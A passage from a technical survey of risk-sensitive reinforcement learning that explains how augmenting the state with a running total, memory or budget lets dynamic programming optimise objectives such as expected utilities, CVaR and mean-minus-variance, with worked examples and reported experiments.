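These limits apply to optimising an objective, and evaluating a fixed policy is easier. For example, dynamic programming on the original states can compute the variance of a policy's return by propagating the return's first two moments backwards together. The difficulty arises when dynamic programming must choose one action and discard the others.

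Discounting narrows the list further because it changes the effective value of $\lambda$ from step to step. Dynamic programming can still optimise an exponential utility by using a different $\lambda$ at each step, but the resulting policy then depends on time as well as the state.

Storing whole return distributions therefore does not, by itself, enlarge the set of objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly. Marthe and colleagues note that adding the accumulated reward to the state is consistent with their theorem, though the resulting algorithms need much more computation.

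### What the total adds

Ávila Pires and colleagues asked the same question for a state that includes the running total. Their objectives are functions $K$ of the probability distribution of $c_0 + G_0$, the offset plus the return. They identified three conditions under which distributional dynamic programming finds an optimal policy, or comes as close to one as desired.

*Indifference to mixtures* requires that if one collection of return distributions is at least as good as another from every augmented state, it is also at least as good when the augmented state is random. Dynamic programming relies on this because the agent usually doesn't know which state its action will lead to.

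*Indifference to $\gamma$* requires that if one return distribution is at least as good as another, it remains so after all returns in both are multiplied by $\gamma$. Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$, so the condition holds trivially.

*Lipschitz continuity* requires a small change in the return distribution to produce a proportionally small change in $K$. The Wasserstein distance measures the change in the distribution as the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The algorithm needs this condition only when the horizon is infinite, so that what holds after any finite number of steps also holds in the limit.

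Indifference to mixtures and indifference to $\gamma$ are both necessary. If either fails, there is an MDP in which the algorithm starts from an optimal return distribution and picks what looks like the best action at every augmented state, but produces a suboptimal policy. With a finite horizon, the two conditions are also sufficient, and value iteration finds an optimal policy after as many rounds as the horizon has steps. With an infinite horizon, if Lipschitz continuity also holds, the error after $n$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$. It is not known whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary in that case.

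For expected utilities the conditions are easy to check. Every expected utility is indifferent to mixtures, and it is Lipschitz exactly when $f$ is. It is indifferent to $\gamma$ when some positive $\alpha$ satisfies

$$f(\gamma x) - f(0) = \alpha\,\bigl(f(x) - f(0)\bigr)$$

for every $x$. For the distance $-\lvert x \rvert$ this gives $\alpha = \gamma$, and for the squared distance $-x^2$ it gives $\alpha = \gamma^2$. The table sets out the consequences, where $x$ is the offset plus the return and the offset is minus the target.

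| Objective | $f(x)$ | Finite, undiscounted | Finite, discounted | Infinite, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | $x$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected distance from a target | $-\lvert x \rvert$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected shortfall below a target | $\min(x, 0)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected squared distance from a target | $-x^2$ | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Probability of exceeding a target | 1 if $x > 0$, else 0 | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
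| Probability of exceeding a target by a margin $m \neq 0$ | 1 if $x > m$, else 0 | Yes | Can fail | Can fail |

In the undiscounted finite case, the answer is yes for every expected utility. The finite-horizon failure in the last row occurs because the update rescales the total at every step but leaves the margin fixed. A designer can avoid it by including the margin in the offset, which gives the result in the row above.

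### A threshold that invites delay

A two-action example shows that the threshold objective fails over an infinite horizon. In each step the agent can wait, which gives no reward, or collect a reward of 1, which ends the run. The discount factor is below 1, the running total starts at 0, and the objective is the probability that the return is positive.

Collecting immediately is optimal, but waiting one step and then collecting gives a return of $\gamma$, which is also positive, so the two plans tie, as does waiting any finite number of steps. A dynamic programming algorithm that breaks every tie in favour of waiting therefore produces a policy that never collects and gets a return of 0, even though each one-step comparison was correct. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that value iteration can fail this way in every round, even if it starts from the optimal return distribution. Policy iteration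 can produce a bad policy in every other round.

The condition on $f$ helps explain the failure. For a threshold at zero, $\alpha$ equals 1, because multiplying a number by $\gamma$ doesn't change its sign. (Ávila Pires and colleagues state that $\alpha$ must be below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is, but this threshold is an exception.) In the next construction, $\alpha$ is the discount factor of an equivalent reward problem. When $\alpha = 1$, that problem has no discounting, so delay doesn't reduce the return.

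### The equivalent reward

When an expected utility satisfies the condition on $f$, the designer can turn it into an ordinary reward on the augmented state. The reward is

$$\tilde r = \alpha f(c') - f(c) + (1 - \alpha) f(0),$$

and the agent discounts it by $\alpha$. The terms cancel from one step to the next, as in the construction from Bowling and colleagues that pays the agent for changes in utility, and the expected return equals the objective minus the constant $f(c_0)$. The proof requires the designed rewards to have bounded expected size and, over an infinite horizon, $f$ to be Lipschitz. Because the equality holds for every policy, this reward recovers the whole ordering as well as the optimum.

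In the undiscounted gamble, the reward is 1 when the total reaches 0 and 0 otherwise. For the expected distance from a target, the reward simplifies to $\lvert c \rvert - \lvert c + r \rvert$, which is how much closer the latest payment brings the agent to the target. In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin arrived at the same kind of reward in a model of animals that regulate quantities such as hunger. Their total has several components, one for each need.

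Most of the benefit comes from remembering the total, and much less from storing return distributions, because ordinary dynamic programming on the augmented state can optimise nearly every expected utility that the distributional version can. Ávila Pires and colleagues find an objective that distinguishes the two methods when the horizon is finite: it equals 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. A coin flip between a safe policy and an unsafe one scores 0, the same as the unsafe policy alone, so the objective fails the coin test and no reward on any augmented state can express it. Distributional dynamic programming can still find a best policy, but an ordinary reward is also enough, since a policy that maximises the probability of a non-negative return will reach probability 1 wherever that is possible.

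With an infinite horizon, even this small advantage is in doubt. Any objective that is indifferent to mixtures and Lipschitz must be an expected utility, so the guarantee covers only expected utilities. It does not cover CVaR, and the methods for CVaR instead optimise an expected utility with a carefully chosen offset.

A designer can also use stored return distributions to evaluate the same policy under several choices of $f$ without recomputing its returns, because the distributions do not depend on the objective.

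### Hitting a target return

Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent called DηN to test whether a neural network could learn to use the running total. It extends QR-DQN, an earlier agent whose network estimates the distribution of future returns for each action. DηN also feeds the total into the network, and it picks the action with the highest expected value of $f$ applied to the sum of the total and the future return.

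They first trained DηN to produce specified returns in a four-by-four grid. One corner gave a reward of 2 per visit, another gave −1, and reaching a third ended the run. The objective was to minimise the expected distance between the return and the target, with $\gamma = 0.997$. During training they drew the starting total at random between −10 and 10, which they describe as essential. The designer could then request any target from the same trained network by setting the starting total.

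Across eight targets between −8 and 7, the average distance from the target over 30 training runs ranged from 0.00 to 0.15. When asked for a return of 7, agents averaged 6.95, and when asked for −8, they averaged −7.87. Some of this error was unavoidable because discounting makes many exact returns unattainable. When Ávila Pires and colleagues asked each agent to reproduce a return it had already achieved, the error was at most about 0.03.

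In a variant with $\gamma = 0.5$ and no negative reward, the agent could control its return by waiting to collect the reward, since discounting halved the reward's value at each step. It matched targets of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.06 to two decimal places.

The video game Pong was a harder test. The usual goal is to win by as many points as possible, but here the agent had to achieve a requested discounted difference in points, which could mean letting the opponent score. The table gives averages over 12 training runs.

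| Requested return | Average return | Average distance from request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every target score except 4, and Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of such high scores.

Two adjustments made these results possible. The researchers cut episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because discounting reduces the value of a point to 0.32 after 25 seconds and to 0.07 after a minute. They also edited the running totals in the recorded data. The game's behaviour does not depend on the running total, so they could replace the starting total of any recorded sequence with a random number and recompute the later totals to get valid training data for a different target. They could not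 reproduce the results without this second step.

The Pong experiment tests an agent's control over its score more than its reactions to luck, because the researchers had switched off the game's usual randomness. A fixed sequence of actions could therefore, in principle, produce each score.

### Reacting to luck and estimation errors

Other grids had random rewards. In one, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained the agent on an objective that counts only its best outcomes. The riskiest route pays about 4.5 with probability 1/8 and nothing with probability 1/8. DηN reached the top return about as often as the route allows but ended with nothing only about 3% of the time, which they attribute to the agent adapting to the rewards it has observed. After a disappointing early reward, the top return was out of reach, so every action had the same value under the objective and the agent chose at random.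 Those choices led it off the risky route by chance, not because the objective favored avoiding zero.

Ties between actions also caused failures. In a risk-averse version of the task, estimation errors sometimes made all actions look equally good when they were not, so the agent wandered. Its accumulated reward was negative, and dividing it by $\gamma$ at each step increased the deficit until no future reward could make up for it.

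Another experiment used a total with two components, time and reward. The agent had to finish quickly while keeping its return above a requested lower bound, and the objective gave any shortfall a weight of 50. With a bound of −6, the best policy walks through penalties and finishes in three steps, but the agent took 4.9 on average. To test whether small errors in the estimated shortfall were responsible, the researchers raised the weight to 500, which should hardly affect an optimal agent. With a bound of 0, the average run lengthened from 5.9 steps to 12.1. Adding the total to the state lets the agent represent a good policy, but some objectives magnify small errors in what the agent has learned.

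These experiments show that a deep network can use the running total. They don't show whether learning return distributions works better than learning ordinary values on the same augmented state, because they include no comparison with an agent trained on the equivalent reward.

### The running maximum and other statistics

The return is only one way to summarise the rewards of a run. The quality of a network route depends on its narrowest link, and a spacecraft designer may care about the highest speed during a landing. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) considers the expected value of any function of the sequence of rewards. Its method adds a memory $h$ to the state and replaces the reward at each step with the change in the function's value at that step. For many functions, $h$ needs to hold only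 one or a few numbers.

| Objective for each run | What the agent remembers | New reward after a payment $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | Largest so far, $m$ | $\max(0, r - m)$ |
| Smallest payment | Smallest so far, $m$ | $\min(0, r - m)$ |
| Product of payments | Product so far, $p$ | $pr - p$ |
| Highest sum reached at any point | Gap $g$ between the highest sum so far and the current sum | $\max(0, r - g)$ |
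| Mean payment divided by its standard deviation | Mean, mean square and number of payments | Change in the ratio |

When the objective is the largest or smallest payment, the new reward at the first step equals that step's payment. In every row, the new rewards add up to the objective, apart from a constant, so the expected returns rank all policies correctly.

Nägele and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with a two-step problem in which the aim is to maximise the smaller of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second step, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a first reward of 1, this action gives an expected minimum of 0.7 and is the better choice. After a first reward of −1, the other action is better because the minimum can no longer rise, but a reward of −2 would lower it. Earlier methods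 for such objectives left the first reward out of the state and failed on this example.

The last row of the table is the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare returns with their volatility. Here volatility means variation within a single run, so each run has its own ratio, and the expected ratio passes the coin test. A ratio of the mean to the standard deviation across runs would fail it.

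Nägele and colleagues tested the method in a simulated moon landing with random wind, where a penalty for the highest speed during the descent was subtracted from the landing reward. They compared it with agents given a penalty on the squared speed at every step, which needs no memory. Across a range of penalty sizes, with five agents for each, the agents that remembered their maximum speed consistently achieved a better trade-off between landing reward and top speed. The comparison agents optimised a substitute for the real objective, so the difference measures what a designer loses by using a memoryless approximation.

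Their second application was less conclusive. Agents traded eleven stock-market sector indices between 2006 and 2021, maximising either the exact Sharpe ratio or a standard step-by-step approximation. On the training years, the exact version averaged 13.33 and the approximation 10.51. On the later years held out for testing, they averaged 0.51 and 0.53, with no significant difference. The agents had overfitted to the training years, which optimising the exact ratio does not prevent.

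For some functions, the memory $h$ may have to be the complete list of past rewards. Nägele and colleagues give conditions under which a fixed number of values is enough, though they warn that the most general condition can be hard to check.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Sometimes the agent has to remember how much each objective currently matters instead of how much reward it has collected. Suppose there is only one state and the agent serves two objectives, A with a discount factor of 0.9 and B with a discount factor of 0.6. At each step it can earn either 1 for A or 2 for B, and the designer wants to maximise the sum of the two discounted returns.

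Valued from the start, serving A at time $t$ is worth $0.9^t$ and serving B is worth $2 \times 0.6^t$. B is worth more at times 0 and 1, and A is worth more from time 2 onwards. The best plan is therefore to serve B twice and then A forever, which gives $2 + 1.2 + 8.1 = 11.3$. A memoryless policy gets 10 if it always serves A, 5 if it always serves B, and between 5 and 10 if it randomises.

The agent can carry out the best plan if it remembers the weight of B relative to A. The weight $w$ starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by $0.6/0.9$. The combined reward is A's reward plus $w$ times B's reward, with an ordinary discount factor of 0.9. Each additional objective requires another such weight. If the discount factors are constant, remembering the time step works just as well, but if they depend on the state or action, the agent has to update the weights at each step.

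Forgetting the weights can be worse than choosing a simple policy. An agent that resets $w$ to 1 at every step always plans to serve B now and switch to A two steps later, so it never switches and ends up with 5. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis concludes that this kind of conflict between present and future plans is unavoidable if the combined reward must be Markov on the original states. Remembering the weights removes the conflict, but it also commits the agent to the priorities it started with. As $w$ approaches zero over time, the agent's choices come to depend almost entirely on the more patient objective.

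## How are CVaR and variance reduced to families of ordinary problems?

An agent that remembers its running total can optimise the expected value of almost any function of its return. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes, is not an expected value of this kind, and neither is the mean return minus a multiple of its variance. An example from Ávila Pires and colleagues shows that CVaR violates independence at $\tau = 1/2$. A guaranteed return of 0 has a CVaR of 0, while an even chance of −1 or 2 has a lower CVaR of −1. Mixing each option equally with a guaranteed return of 2 reverses the order, because the first mixture has a CVaR of 0 and the second has a CVaR of 0.5.

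No reward on any augmented state can therefore rank policies by CVaR, and the coin test shows the same for variance. But a designer can still find a best policy for either objective by solving a family of ordinary problems and keeping the best solution.

### Swapping two maximisations

Suppose an objective $F$ gives each policy the highest of a family of expected values:

$$F(\pi) = \max_b \mathbb{E}^\pi[f_b].$$

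Here $b$ is a parameter and each $f_b$ is a function of the trajectory. For a fixed $b$, the expected value of $f_b$ is linear in the trajectory distribution, so an ordinary reward can express it once the state includes extra memory. $F$ is usually not linear, because different policies can have different best values of $b$.

Finding the best policy means maximising over both $\pi$ and $b$, and two maximisations can always change places:

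$$\max_\pi \max_b \mathbb{E}^\pi[f_b] = \max_b \max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi[f_b].$$

On the right-hand side, the inner problem is an ordinary augmented MDP for each $b$. The outer problem is a search over $b$.

An objective of this form is convex in the trajectory distribution, so a mixture of two policies never scores more than the average of their scores. This is because the mixture has to use the same $b$ for both policies, while each policy alone can use its best $b$. Randomising therefore never helps, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

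If several policies solve the inner problem for the best parameter $b^*$, they are all optimal for $F$. Any such policy $\pi$ has $F(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}^\pi[f_{b^*}]$, and the right-hand side is the highest value of $F$ that any policy can reach.

With a finite horizon, every continuous convex function of the trajectory distribution has this form, but $b$ may need as many components as there are trajectories. CVaR and variance are practical cases because their $b$ is a single number.

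### CVaR as a search over targets

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published the formula for CVaR in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_b \left( b + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[\min(G - b, 0)] \right).$$

The number $b$ acts as a target for the return $G$. The expectation is minus the expected shortfall below $b$, which is zero if $G$ always reaches $b$.

To see why the formula holds, we can take any $b$. The term $\min(G-b, 0)$ is at most $G - b$ over the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes and at most 0 over the rest. Its expectation is therefore at most $\tau(\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau - b)$, so the bracket is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau$. The two are equal when $b$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the return, the value that separates the worst fraction $\tau$ from the rest.

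In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this formula to optimise CVaR in an MDP. For a given $b$, the running total starts at $-b$, and the agent minimises the total's expected shortfall below zero. Dynamic programming can solve this problem with or without discounting, as the table of expected utilities in the previous section showed. The designer then divides the expected shortfall by $\tau$, subtracts the result from $b$, and picks the $b$ that gives the highest value.

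The two-step gamble illustrates the method. The first payment is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a safe 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. At $\tau = 1/2$, CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Always playing safe returns 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its CVaR is 1. Always gambling returns 0, 2, 3 or 5 with equal probability, so its CVaR is also 1. Randomising between the two without looking at the first payment gives 1 as well, whatever the probabilities.

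| Target $b$ | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 2 | Expected shortfall | $b$ minus twice the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Either | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Either | Either | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | Gamble | Safe | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Gamble | Either | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Gamble | Gamble | 2.5 | 0 |

The best target is 3, and the corresponding policy gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 2. It returns 0 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, so the worst half of its outcomes averages 1.5.

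The agent has to keep the target chosen at the start. After a first payment of 0, the gamble on its own has a CVaR of 0 and the safe payment has a CVaR of 1, so an agent that recalculated at this point would play safe. It would also play safe after a 2, and its CVaR over the whole run would fall to 1. Gambling after a 0 is better when judged from the start because only a quarter of all runs then return 0, so the worst half also includes runs that return 3.

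### How fine the search must be

The problems in this family differ only in their starting totals. Dynamic programming on the augmented state finds the best action for every running total, so one computation solves the problem for every target, and the designer only has to compare the scores. The same policy works for every risk level $\tau$, but each level has its own starting total.

Ávila Pires and colleagues compare the scores on a grid of starting totals with spacing $\varepsilon$. Their policy has an expected shortfall within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from every starting total, and they state that its CVaR is within $4\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Their proof omits a factor of $1/\tau$. The CVaR formula divides the shortfall by $\tau$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in the shortfall can become an error of $\varepsilon/\tau$ in CVaR. With the factor restored, the loss is at most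 $\varepsilon(1 + 1/\tau)$, provided the grid extends past the best starting total.

The stated bound therefore holds for $\tau$ of at least 1/3 but can fail for smaller values. For example, one policy might always return 0, while another returns −10 in 1% of runs and 0 otherwise. Their expected shortfalls differ by at most 0.1 for any target, but at $\tau = 0.01$ their CVaRs differ by 10. A designer who cares about rare disasters therefore has to solve the inner problem very accurately.

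Ávila Pires and colleagues leave the range of the grid to be chosen for each problem. The best target is a quantile of the return, so if all returns lie between known limits, the target does too.

### The upper tail

A designer may instead want to maximise the average over the best fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. This suits searches such as the one for faster matrix multiplication algorithms, where a few exceptional results are valuable and bad ones can simply be thrown away. The corresponding formula has a minimum in place of the maximum:

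$$\min_b \left( b + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(G - b, 0)] \right).$$

The designer now has to maximise, over policies, a minimum over $b$, and swapping these two operations can change the result. Ávila Pires and colleagues justify the swap by noting that dynamic programming finds one policy that is optimal for every starting total. But that policy can act differently for different starting totals, while the minimum over $b$ is taken for a single way of acting.

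A one-step choice shows the problem. Let $\tau = 1/2$. Option A always gives a reward of 1, and option B gives 3 with probability 1/4 and −10 otherwise. The best half of outcomes averages 1 for A and −3.5 for B. But an agent that chooses B with probability 2/3 and A otherwise receives 3 in a sixth of runs and 1 in a third of them. These runs are its best half, and they average 5/3.

The exchange is valid here if the agent may randomise, and the search over $b$ finds the optimal score of 5/3 at $b = 1/3$. At that value, A and B tie in the inner problem, and an algorithm that returns either one alone has the wrong policy even though it found the optimal score. To get the right policy, the designer has to mix A and B so that the return exceeds $b$ with probability exactly $\tau$. Other concave objectives raise the same difficulty.

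### Mean minus variance

In 1952, Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by the mean and variance of their returns. Extending this to a sequence of decisions took nearly half a century, because variance does not decompose over time as an expectation does. The expected return is the average, over possible first outcomes, of the expected return given each outcome. Averaging the variances in the same way leaves out how much those conditional expectations differ from one another.

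The variance of a return is its smallest expected squared distance from any fixed number:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \min_y \mathbb{E}[(G - y)^2].$$

The minimum occurs when $y$ is the mean. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean therefore gives another objective that is a maximum of expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda \mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_y \mathbb{E}[G - \lambda(G - y)^2].$$

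Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, call $y$ the "pseudo mean" and build the augmented MDP explicitly. The memory starts at $y$, and the agent subtracts each reward from it. The agent receives its usual rewards, minus a final penalty of $\lambda$ times the square of the value left in memory. The best policy is deterministic and depends on the time, the state and the current memory value.

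In the earlier example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more, with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 4$. If $y = 1$, final returns of 0, 1 and 2 are worth −4, 1 and −2, so the agent chooses 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1. This is the optimal policy, with a score of 1.

This policy turns down a free payment after a lucky start. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) warn that agents with mean-variance objectives may seek losses after unexpectedly large early rewards, to keep the variance small. CVaR creates no such incentive, because it never decreases when some returns rise and none fall.

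### Searching for the right mean

With a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions, the range of $y$ splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. Xia and Yu prove that the best inner score is a concave quadratic function of $y$ within each interval. The whole curve can still have several peaks.

Alternating between two steps avoids checking every $y$. The first step sets $y$ to the mean return of the current policy, and the second finds the best policy for that $y$. The score rises with each change of policy, and the procedure stops after finitely many rounds at a local optimum.

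In the example with the penalty of 4, the algorithm's result depends on its first policy. If that policy always chooses 0, its mean return is 0.5. The best response to $y = 0.5$ is to choose the opposite of the first payment, which is the optimal policy. But if the first policy always chooses 1, its mean return is 1.5. With $y = 1.5$, returns of 0, 1 and 2 are worth −9, 0 and 1, so always choosing 1 remains the best response. The algorithm then stops with a score of 0.5, half the optimum.

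Xia and Yu also give a condition under which their algorithm finds the global optimum, and they show that multi-period portfolio selection satisfies it. In their numerical experiments, the algorithm found the global optimum for portfolio selection and queueing control, but only local optima for inventory management.

For portfolios, their solution agrees with one that Duan Li and Wan-Lung Ng published in 2000. As Cui, Li and Li (2013), in *Unified Framework of Mean-Field Formulations for Optimal Multi-period Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, describe it, Li and Ng replaced the original problem with a family of problems that each minimise

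$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda x_T^2 - \theta x_T],$$

where $x_T$ is the investor's final wealth and $\theta$ is a parameter. They solved each of these with a formula and then found the right $\theta$. Expanding the square in Xia and Yu's objective gives the same family, with $\theta = 1 + 2\lambda y$. Li and Ng did not need to add a running total because an investor's current wealth already records past gains and losses.

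*Scenario-decomposition Solution Framework for Nonseparable Stochastic Control Problems* (Huang, Li and Long, 2020) traces an earlier method, related to Li and Ng's, to Moshe Sniedovich. In 1986 he converted objectives built from two additive quantities into separable problems and applied the idea to minimising variance.

Cui and colleagues avoid the parameter by splitting wealth into its expected value and its deviation from that value, and treating both as part of the state. The variance then becomes an ordinary expected squared deviation. But the expected wealth depends on what the policy would do in every possible run, so an agent cannot compute it from its own experience, and it is not a memory in the sense used here.

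### What makes variance hard

The running total can take many values, which limits how fast any exact method can be. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy meets given bounds on the mean and variance, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. With probability 1/2, a run ends immediately with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent chooses whether to add or subtract each number in the list, and the total is its return. The return has zero variance exactly when this total is 0, which means the added numbers and the subtracted numbers have equal sums. Deciding whether zero variance is possible is therefore as hard as solving the splitting problem.

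Their theorem concerns limits on the variance, but the construction also covers mean minus variance. If the choices add up to $S$, the mean is $S/2$ and the variance is $S^2/4$. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 3$, the score is $S/2 - 3S^2/4$, which is 0 if $S = 0$ and negative for every other integer. The best score is therefore 0 if an equal split exists and negative if it doesn't.

The difficulty comes from large or very precise rewards. If every reward is a whole number between $-K$ and $K$ and the run lasts $T$ steps, the running total has at most $2KT + 1$ values. With ten states, 20 steps and rewards between $-100$ and $100$, there are at most 40,010 augmented states. For this case, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm that decides whether some policy can achieve an exact mean while keeping the variance within a limit. The algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running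 time is polynomial in $K$ but not in the number of digits in $K$.

The algorithm works with the mean and the expected squared return, which are both linear in how often the agent visits each augmented state. The pairs of these values that policies can achieve therefore form a convex set, which linear programming can search, but the corresponding pairs of mean and variance may not. To approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance, Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the range of means into small intervals and find the smallest expected squared return in each. If rewards are not whole numbers, they first round each one down to a multiple of a small $\delta$, which changes the mean and the expected squared return by at most $2KT^2\delta$.

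Adding the running total to the state gives the agent better policies and also makes the best one easier to compute. For policies that see only the time and the original state, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is NP-hard even when all the numbers are small, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

A limit on variance differs from a penalty in that randomising can help. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may be at most 1/2. The only deterministic policy within the limit has a mean reward of 0. Choosing the second action with probability 1/4 raises the mean to 1/4, with a variance of 7/16. An agent that is not allowed to randomise can benefit from remembering an irrelevant random event and basing its choice on it. An agent that can randomise gains nothing from remembering more than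 the time, the state and the running total.

### When the parameter is a function

CVaR at a single level depends only on the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. A spectral risk measure instead assigns a weight to every quantile of the return, and the weights never increase as outcomes improve. Equivalently, it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, where CVaR at $\tau = 1$ is the ordinary mean.

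If the average contains three levels, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula applies to each with its own target, and the designer searches over three numbers. A smooth set of weights involves infinitely many levels. The parameter is then a whole function, as Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, explain. For weights that stay bounded, the objective is

$$\max_h \left( \mathbb{E}[h(G)] + k(h) \right),$$

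where $h$ ranges over concave functions and $k(h)$ depends on $h$ and the chosen weights but not on the policy. For CVaR, the best $h$ is a line that rises until it reaches the target and is flat from there.

As before, we can swap the maximisations over $h$ and the policy. For each $h$, the inner problem is then to find a policy that maximises the expected value of a fixed function of the return. To allow for discounting, Moghimi and Ku store the same two numbers as Bäuerle and Rieder: the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor.

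The outer search is harder because no grid can cover all concave functions. In 2021, Bäuerle and Alexander Glauner approximated $h$ with straight segments and searched for the best one with a general-purpose global optimiser. Much as Xia and Yu do for variance, Moghimi and Ku alternate between computing the best $h$ for the current policy and training a new policy for that $h$. Their agent learns the distribution of returns, so they can compute $h$ from its quantiles with a formula.

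They prove that the score rises from round to round and never exceeds the true optimum, but not that it reaches the optimum. It can fall short in the two-step gamble with plain CVaR at $\tau = 1/2$. An agent that always plays safe returns 1 or 3, and the formula sets its target to the lower of these. With a target of 1, playing safe after a 0 is again the best response, so the CVaR stays at 1, below the optimum of 1.5. When the parameter is a single number, a grid search avoids this problem.

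### Remembering the risk level instead

The running total is continuous and may have no natural bounds, which makes it awkward to store in a table. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the agent remember a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. The paper presents this method as the first algorithm with error guarantees for CVaR in MDPs.

Their method starts from another description of CVaR, as the lowest expected return an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if it can multiply each probability by at most $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 1/2$, for example, the adversary can double the probability of every outcome in the worst half and rule out the rest. Chow and colleagues pointed out that CVaR therefore also measures the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget.

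The adversary can also act one step at a time. If it multiplies the probability of the next state by $\xi$, the risk level there becomes $\tau\xi$, and the rest of the run contributes its CVaR at that level. Chow and colleagues built a dynamic programming algorithm on this rule. At each state and risk level, the adversary chooses how to change the probabilities, and the agent chooses the best action for the resulting risk level.

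Many later methods built on this algorithm, and a second group published another proof of it in 2022. But Hau and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can return a suboptimal policy however finely the designer divides the range of risk levels. The step-by-step rule is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, but the error arises when the algorithm uses the rule to choose actions.

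Raising the prize in the two-step gamble from 3 to 4, while keeping $\tau = 1/2$, shows this. The best policy still gambles only after a 0, and its CVaR is still 1.5. Let $z$ be the risk level after a first payment of 0. The level after a 2 is then $1 - z$, because the two levels must average 1/2. The adversary's expected return is $z$ times the CVaR after a 0, plus $(1 - z)$ times the CVaR after a 2.

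| Risk level $z$ after a 0 | Always safe | Gamble only after a 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The adversary picks the $z$ that makes the result lowest. It picks $z = 1$ against an agent that always plays safe and $z = 1/2$ against one that gambles only after a 0, so the true CVaRs of these policies are 1 and 1.5. The algorithm instead finds the lowest number in the last column, 1.67, which no policy achieves. It lets the agent play safe when $z$ is low and gamble when $z$ is high, as if the agent could choose after the adversary. The safe payment and the gamble tie at $z = 2/3$, and if the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the safe payment, it returns a policy with a CVaR of only 1.

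The running-total method avoids this problem because it maximizes over its parameter, the target. The designer picks both the target and the policy for the agent's benefit, so letting the agent choose its policy after seeing the target doesn't change the optimum. In the risk-level method, an adversary chooses the parameter, so the order of the two choices matters.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failures to this kind of mismatch. For deterministic policies that depend on the state and the current risk level, they compared the value that dynamic programming assigns with the policy's true CVaR. The assigned value is never lower than the true CVaR, but it can be higher. The two are equal only if the risk levels that determine the policy's actions are consistent with those the adversary would choose against the resulting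 behaviour. In the example above they are inconsistent, and the assigned value is too high by 0.17 or 0.67, depending on how the algorithm breaks the tie.

Some limitations would remain even with a better algorithm. Godbout and Durand construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting risk levels, because different starting levels require incompatible actions. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level the designer cares about.

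The risk level can still help to explain a policy found by another method. Moghimi and Ku, for example, first optimise a policy using the accumulated reward, then fix it and calculate how its risk preference changes during a run.

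## How do cost and risk budgets enter the state?

Designers often want to limit harm as well as maximise reward. A delivery robot may have to finish its round on one battery charge, and a spacecraft may have to keep its probability of crashing below 5%. The state can record how much of each allowance remains, but the two change in different ways.

### Two kinds of budget

A cost budget falls by the cost the agent actually incurs. If a run may cost at most $d$ and a step costs $l(s,a)$, the remaining budget starts at $z_0 = d$ and follows

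$$z' = \frac{z - l(s,a)}{\gamma_l},$$

where $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for costs. This is the running total with its sign reversed, and the update is fixed.

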